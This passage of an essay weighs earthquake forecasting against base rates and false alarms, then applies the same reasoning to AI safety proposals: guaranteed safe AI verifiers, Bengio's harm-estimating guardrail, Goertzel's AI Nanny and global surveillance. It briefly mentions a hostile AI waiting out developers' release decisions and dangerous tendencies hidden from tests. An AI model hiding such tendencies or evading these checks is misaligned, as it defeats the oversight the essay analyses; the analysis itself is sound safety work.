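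On the other hand, an attacker can often choose when and where to act, and may need to succeed only once. If defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, they have only about a 37% chance of stopping all of 100 independent attempts. They also don't know which of many possible attacks is coming, so they have to spread their efforts.

Barak and Edelman expect people to use AI to defend themselves, for example by producing far more software with mathematically proven security. They acknowledge that human partners are probably no longer needed in chess. According to oliviahelens, teams of people and computers stopped outperforming computers alone around 2013. But chess has no hidden information or outside disturbances, so it is the kind of game where a small advantage in calculation matters most. Weaker defenders should be able to keep up better in a more chaotic contest.

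AI Impacts still thinks it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence. People are bad at many things that have nothing to do with chaos, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. This seems the better judgement, because chaos narrows the gap between the two sides when they try to predict the same unpredictable event, but it does not help a side that is slower, outnumbered or worse at finding flaws in software.

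Defenders who build AI also have to predict how a new AI will behave once people start using it. Amodei writes that AI models behave differently in different circumstances, so a dangerous tendency could develop in training without showing up in tests. Nobody has shown that this is a permanent limit like the one on predicting pinball, and better methods may well overcome it. Until they do, developers have to decide whether to release an AI when they can't reliably predict what it will do, while a hostile AI could wait to see what they decide.

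## What the limits imply for proposals that use AI to protect people

Some proposals to protect people would use AI to warn them of earthquakes and other natural disasters. Others would use AI to check what AI systems or people are about to do, and to stop anything dangerous. The value of a warning depends on how good the forecast is, how rare the harm is, and what people can do about it in time.

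### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose that a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a large earthquake in any given week, or about one earthquake every 190 years. An AI operates a detector that sounds an alarm in 90% of the weeks with an earthquake and in only 1% of the weeks without one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is right is

(0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.009

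or 0.9%. The city below the fault would have a false alarm about every two years. An alarm raises the probability of an earthquake about 90-fold, but more than 99% of alarms are still false.

| Share of quiet weeks with an alarm | Share of alarms that are right | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 2 years |
| 0.1% | 8% | 19 years |
| 0.01% | 47% | 190 years |
| 0.001% | 90% | 1,900 years |

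Catching more earthquakes would hardly make a detector's alarms more reliable. Even a detector that missed none would be right in only 1% of its alarms if it gave false alarms in 1% of quiet weeks. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but a superintelligence can do that only if the fault looks different before a large earthquake than it does in a quiet week. Researchers looking for precursors have not yet found a reliable difference.

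### When a weak forecast is worth acting on

An alarm that is right 0.9% of the time can still be useful if the response is cheap. Suppose that a measure costs C and avoids a loss of L if the earthquake comes. With an earthquake probability of p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so the measure is worth taking when

p > C/L

In *Cost–benefit analyses to assess the potential of Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, Douglas and Azarbakht (2020) write the same rule as a benefit-to-cost ratio, R = pL/C, which has to exceed 1. The table uses their rough estimates, some of which come from an earlier plan for northern Italy.

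| Measure | Cost | Avoidable loss | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving 100 boxes off high shelves | $200 | $10,000 | 2% |
| Sending more soldiers and firefighters | €5,000 | €1 million | 0.5% |
| Taking down a heavy shop sign | $20 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| Restocking emergency supplies | €1,000 | €500,000 | 0.2% |
| Emptying a petrochemical store | €20,000 | €20 million | 0.1% |

The figure for the sign is based on a 1 in 100 chance that it kills someone when it falls, and a value of $1 million per life. The detector's alarm would justify every action in the table except moving the boxes. It would justify shutting down a city for a week only if the shutdown avoided a loss more than 110 times its cost.

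A forecast also makes no difference to a measure that is worth its cost at the ordinary weekly probability of 0.01%, because people should take that measure every week without waiting for an alarm. The detector therefore matters only for measures that, if the event happens, avoid losses of between about 110 and 10,000 times their cost.

Published estimates of how much the daily probability of a damaging earthquake can rise before a main shock range from about 20-fold to 1,000-fold, but Douglas and Azarbakht note that the probability over the following days or weeks generally stays below 5%. They conclude that measures costing less than 1% of the avoidable loss can be worthwhile in the more seismically active parts of the Mediterranean, but rarely in northern Europe. *Decision support system for community earthquake drills* (Azarbakht and Douglas, 2022) considers one such measure, practising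 what to do in an earthquake.

Hurricane forecasts justify much more expensive measures because the storm already exists and has a substantial chance of hitting the places in its path. An extra day's notice can therefore save many lives. The closest equivalent for earthquakes is the period after a large one, when the chance of another damaging shock is unusually high. *The pursuit of reliable earthquake forecasting* (Mousavi, Cattania and Beroza, 2025) reports that many governments publish aftershock forecasts for the public and emergency services, while longer-term forecasts inform building codes and insurance rates.

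### False reassurance at L'Aquila

Small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila for three months before the magnitude 6.3 earthquake of 6 April 2009. Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016), in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, calculated the probabilities forecasters could have given beforehand. The chance of an earthquake that large was normally about 0.002% a day. Just before the earthquake, the chance was 0.005% or 0.01%, according to two versions of ETAS.

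In one calculation, they assume that evacuating a person costs $50 a day and that a life is worth $1 million. Evacuation is then worth the cost if the person's chance of dying that day is above 1 in 20,000. If the chance of an earthquake that day is 0.01%, a person's risk reaches that level only in a building so weak that the earthquake would kill half the people inside.

Gulia and colleagues then added the *b*-value, which was not part of the ETAS forecast. The *b*-value tends to fall as stress rises, and it had dropped from 1.0 to 0.66 in the last week before the earthquake. With this drop included, the daily probability reached 0.45%, about 225 times its normal level. At that probability, evacuating a building is worthwhile if the earthquake would kill just over 1% of the people inside. In their full risk calculation, evacuating the weakest buildings became worthwhile three days before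 the earthquake.

This forecast would have been extremely valuable at the time, but they made it years later, for a sequence they knew had ended in disaster. They accept that the method needs testing on sequences that did not end in disaster, and then on future ones.

The official response failed in a simpler way, by giving false reassurance. Before a meeting of Italy's Major Risks Commission on 31 March, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, said in a recorded interview that the tremors made a large earthquake less likely because they were releasing energy. Small earthquakes actually make a large one more likely. Prosecutors alleged that some residents relied on official reassurance and stayed indoors on the night of the earthquake, when they would normally have left their homes after a foreshock.

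In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official, De Bernardinis, of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Eos reports that an appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014 and gave De Bernardinis a suspended two-year sentence. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals in November 2015, according to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, and Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that the court upheld De Bernardinis's conviction. The prosecution accused the defendants of poor risk assessment and false reassurance, not of failing to predict the earthquake, though many people believe otherwise.

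Leaving the house after a foreshock is a minor inconvenience, so even a weak forecast can justify it. The residents who had this habit needed someone to tell them that the danger was still small but had increased. An AI could have told them that using the models that existed in 2009.

### Japan's megaquake advisories

Japan has a formal system for acting on weak forecasts. The Nankai Trough, an undersea plate boundary about 800 kilometres long, produces earthquakes of magnitude 8 to 9 every 100 to 200 years. The Star's *Japan alerts on megathrust earthquake amid rising Nankai Trough seismic activity* (2025) reports an official estimate of a 70% to 80% chance of another within 30 years, an average of roughly 0.1% a week.

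On 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory for the Nankai Trough. Worldwide, only about one in several hundred earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more is followed within a week by one of magnitude 8 or more. If the probability of such a large earthquake had risen from 0.1% to about 0.4%, the advisory changed whether a protective measure was worth taking only if the measure would prevent losses of between 250 and 1,000 times its cost when the earthquake struck.

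The official advice broadly fits this. The Japanese disaster information service Safety tips tells people under such an advisory to continue with daily life, review their preparations and be ready to leave at once if a tsunami warning follows. But some places closed their beaches, travellers cancelled bookings, and local governments told The Japan Times they did not know how to respond.

Some scientists also doubted that the danger had increased much. Toda and Stein (2024), in *Japan’s magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning. How likely is this scenario?*, pointed out that earthquakes of about magnitude 7 occur in that zone roughly every 30 years, probably without setting off larger ones. The Japan Times (2024) reports that critics consider the system unscientific and think it does more harm than good.

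The advisory expired after a week without a megaquake. That outcome is almost no evidence of whether the advisory was justified, because if 0.4% was the right probability, about 249 of every 250 such advisories should end this way. A superintelligence would have the same difficulty proving its value, because its advisories could be perfectly calibrated and still all look wrong for decades.

The Japanese government has since decided to make its guidance more specific, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government to revise Nankai Trough quake guidelines to prevent confusion* (2025). Its main plan for the trough doesn't depend on knowing when an earthquake will happen. The plan aims to cut expected deaths by 80%. It recommends embankments, evacuation buildings and more regular drills, according to *Japan updates ‘megaquake’ preparedness plan*.

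### Warnings after the rupture begins

Early warning systems avoid the problem of rare events by issuing alerts only after an earthquake has started. Sensors near the source detect the first, weaker waves, and a radio or internet message reaches distant places before the stronger waves do. The strong waves travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second, so they take about 29 seconds to reach a city 100 kilometres away.

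Google uses the motion sensors in Android phones to detect earthquakes and send alerts, which makes warnings possible in countries without dense networks of seismometers. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that over three years the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month and delivered alerts in 98 countries.

Android's earthquake alert system performed especially well in the magnitude 6.2 Marmara Ereğlisi earthquake in Türkiye in 2025. According to Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, the system detected the earthquake 5.31 seconds after it began and alerted more than 16 million people. Its precision was 99%, which normally means that 99% of alerts were correct. The median warning time was 56 seconds for weak shaking, which people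 mostly feel far from the source. People closer to the source were in more danger and had less time.

Results across many earthquakes are less impressive. In a survey of more than 1.5 million users, 36% said the alert came before they felt shaking, 28% during it and 23% afterwards, according to Scimex's *Android's quake detection provides early warning for a third of users*. *Google alerts offer quick, cheap earthquake warnings* (Ahmed, 2025) reports that the system alerted more than half a million users in the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye and Syria, but that some alerts came after the shaking had begun.

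More intelligence can improve earthquake warning systems only up to a point. If detection takes 5.31 seconds, the strong waves have travelled about 19 kilometres by then, and nobody within that distance can get a warning in time. Even instant detection would give everyone else only about five seconds more. That might be enough for someone to get under a table, or for a control system to start braking a train, but not to evacuate a building.

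### Buildings that don't need a date

A correct prediction would let people leave, but most of their homes would still collapse. Stronger buildings protect both people and property, whenever the earthquake comes. The same cost-loss rule applies to both approaches. The fault with a 1 in 10,000 weekly chance of a large earthquake has about a 23% chance of at least one during a building's 50-year life. Ignoring interest rates, strengthening the building pays if it costs less than 23% of the loss it avoids, while a measure taken after the detector's alarm must cost less than 0.9% of the loss it avoids.

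However, strengthening old buildings is expensive. Douglas and Azarbakht cite studies which found that extensive strengthening was often not worth the cost, or barely worth it, except for the weakest buildings and those with many occupants. AI could make strengthening considerably more worthwhile by identifying the buildings most likely to collapse and designing cheaper ways to strengthen them. After an earthquake, it could also direct rescuers to the worst damage. None of these uses requires predicting an earthquake, so a government with limited money should probably fund them before it funds AI for earthquake prediction.

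### Proving that an AI's actions are safe

Engineers have long protected people without forecasting the exact conditions a structure will face, such as the date of each storm. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while fewer than 0.4% of modern bridges fail per decade. Engineers achieved this by working out which loads a bridge must withstand and building it to cope with all of them.

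Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use this example to argue for a similar approach to AI. They propose combining three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks the AI against the specification and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of harm.

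The world model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, so the specification determines how far ahead the model must forecast. To keep a robot from hitting anyone, the model may need to forecast only a few seconds ahead. To ensure that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the model would need to account for whatever people might do with the advice, perhaps years later.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too chaotic for any model to be accurate enough. One of their replies is that a model should include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Suppose that the verifier proves an AI safe for n steps according to the model, and that the model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step. The AI is then safe in the real world with probability at least

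(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1%, the guarantee is 99% after 10 steps, 37% after 1,000 and practically zero after 10,000. A controller that acts once a second for a day takes 86,400 steps, so a 99% guarantee would require ε to be below about 1 in 8.6 million. The formula gives a valid guarantee, but over a long horizon it may be too weak to be useful.

A better way to handle chaos is to prove that the AI is safe for every outcome the model allows. Nobody can predict where a pinball will be after 20 bounces, but it is easy to prove that it will stay on a table with high enough walls. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, by giving the verifier a set of things a person might do. A larger set makes the proof safer but lets fewer useful actions pass. If the set includes every possible human reaction, the verifier might have to reject nearly everything a chatbot could say.

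They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can, an accurate enough world model must be possible. This is their weakest reply, because the verifier needs an accurate long-range model, while an AI that relies on speed, numbers or feedback can be dangerous without one.

Their final reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and an advantage, but stating an assumption doesn't make it easier to check. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous, because the answer also depends on the state of human cells, which someone has to measure.

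### Accurate models and safe decisions

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or the control of equipment. A model with good average accuracy can also forecast extremes poorly, as with AI weather models.

One remedy is to keep checking the model against events. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that an AI learns from experience but that a verifier can still analyse, and whose error can be measured. In a similar design, a monitor compares the model's forecasts with what happens, and a simple backup controller takes over if the two disagree. The forecasts then have to be accurate only until the backup can act. This works for a machine that can stop safely, but not for an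 action such as releasing an engineered organism that spreads.

The best-funded attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice has moved away from physical systems for now. The British research agency ARIA gave its Safeguarded AI programme £59 million and planned to demonstrate guarantees for systems that control physical equipment. It has since cancelled the second phase of that work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove software and hardware secure.

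In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that it changed direction because AI had advanced faster than he expected and work on information technology would have an effect sooner, so the change doesn't show that modelling the physical world had failed. In the programme's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, his successor, Ammann, adds that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper" has become less likely. Software is also much easier to model than the physical world, because a program's code almost completely describes what it will do.

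Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to power grids, medical devices and scientific models. For weather, climate and similar subjects, she suggests verifiers may have to check for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent climate model does not contradict itself, but its forecasts can be wrong.

### An AI that estimates the probability of harm

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators propose a Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. They suggest using it as a guardrail for other AIs, without requiring a proof for each action. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action leads to harm, and block the action if the probability exceeded a set threshold.

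When dangerous actions are rare, most of a guardrail's alarms can be false, as with forecasts of rare events. Suppose that an AI proposes a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and that the guardrail catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the safe ones. It blocks 90 dangerous actions and about 10,000 safe ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are right. But blocking an action usually costs much less than evacuating a city, because the AI can often propose another. If a block costs $1 and the harm would cost $1 million, the guardrail should block any action with more than a one in a million chance of causing the harm. The ten dangerous actions it misses are a greater worry than the safe ones it blocks.

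When the evidence fits several theories, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024) suggests relying on the most pessimistic plausible one. Suppose three theories put an action's chance of causing harm at 0.1%, 1% and 20%, and actions are blocked when the risk is above 10%. The average, about 7%, would allow the action, but the most pessimistic estimate would block it. If the true theory is among the three, the real risk is at most 20%. Including more theories makes it more likely that the true one is among them, but also that a far-fetched one blocks a harmless action.

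The latest paper on the proposal asks whether the predictor itself might become dangerous. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for the effects of its answers. The data would also distinguish facts from claims, so that the predictor learns "someone wrote X" rather than "X is true". Under certain assumptions, they prove that

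probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The researchers argue that both numbers should be small, because a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards it for doing so. They have not measured either number, and they describe what the data processing must achieve but don't give a finished method for it.

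More importantly for forecasting, the theorem covers deception and hidden goals but not honest mistakes. Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the available data, and leave open whether the data are good enough to reveal the danger. The day before the L'Aquila earthquake, an honest predictor might have given a 0.01% chance of disaster. That could have been the best estimate the evidence allowed, and it would have been too low to trigger an alarm.

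These proposals handle uncertainty partly by withholding answers. The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent, and blocks the answer if the difference is too large. This comparison also deals with much of the problem of chaos. Almost any action will eventually change which storms form, but if nobody can foresee how, the estimated risk of a storm next year is the same either way, so that risk does not cause the guardrail to block the action.

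An AI can safely refuse to act only where doing nothing is safe. A chatbot can decline to answer, but an AI that balances a power grid must act every second, and withholding a correct flood warning could kill people. Such systems need a fallback already shown to be safe.

### Guardian AI and global monitoring

The most ambitious proposals would have AI watch over the whole world. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel discussed an "AI Nanny" somewhat more intelligent than people. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies until people understood them better, and would have to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

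This proposal requires much longer forecasts than the others. The guardian would have to judge which lines of research will become dangerous, perhaps decades before anyone makes the discoveries. Goertzel also wanted it to avoid actions that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance, so it would need to predict public opinion. It could correct some mistakes later, but if it wrongly suppressed a technology, people might never find out what the world had lost. If its judgement were seriously wrong, no one else would have the power to stop it.

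Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers a world in which a new technology lets a small group, or even one person, cause mass destruction. One response he examines is for everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who could intervene. Bostrom recognises that such a system could also support a terrible dictatorship.

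Monitoring of this kind needs much less foresight than Goertzel's guardian would. It can wait until preparations have started, just as an earthquake early warning system waits until a quake has started. Building a weapon takes time and leaves physical traces, so the AI only has to recognise the preparations and predict the next few hours or days, rather than what a person will decide in ten years.

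But when attackers are rare, most alarms can be false even if the AI is very accurate. Suppose that 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are preparing an attack on a given day, and that the AI flags 99% of them and wrongly flags only one in a million of the others. That gives 990 correct alarms and about 8,000 false ones. If human officers then clear 99% of the innocent people flagged and none of the guilty, about 80 false alarms remain, and more than 90% of the final alarms are correct. A second check therefore helps a lot, as long as the officers don't make the same mistakes as the AI.

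Even so, the system misses ten attackers. If any one of them could destroy a city, that is far too many. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 1,000, the system would need about a 99.999% chance of stopping each one, even when attackers know about the cameras and try to fool them. Better sensors and a superintelligence might come close to that, but only with more complete surveillance, which would make the system's errors or abuse more dangerous. Making attacks harder, for example by restricting key materials or developing vaccines in advance, would protect people from the attackers the AI misses.
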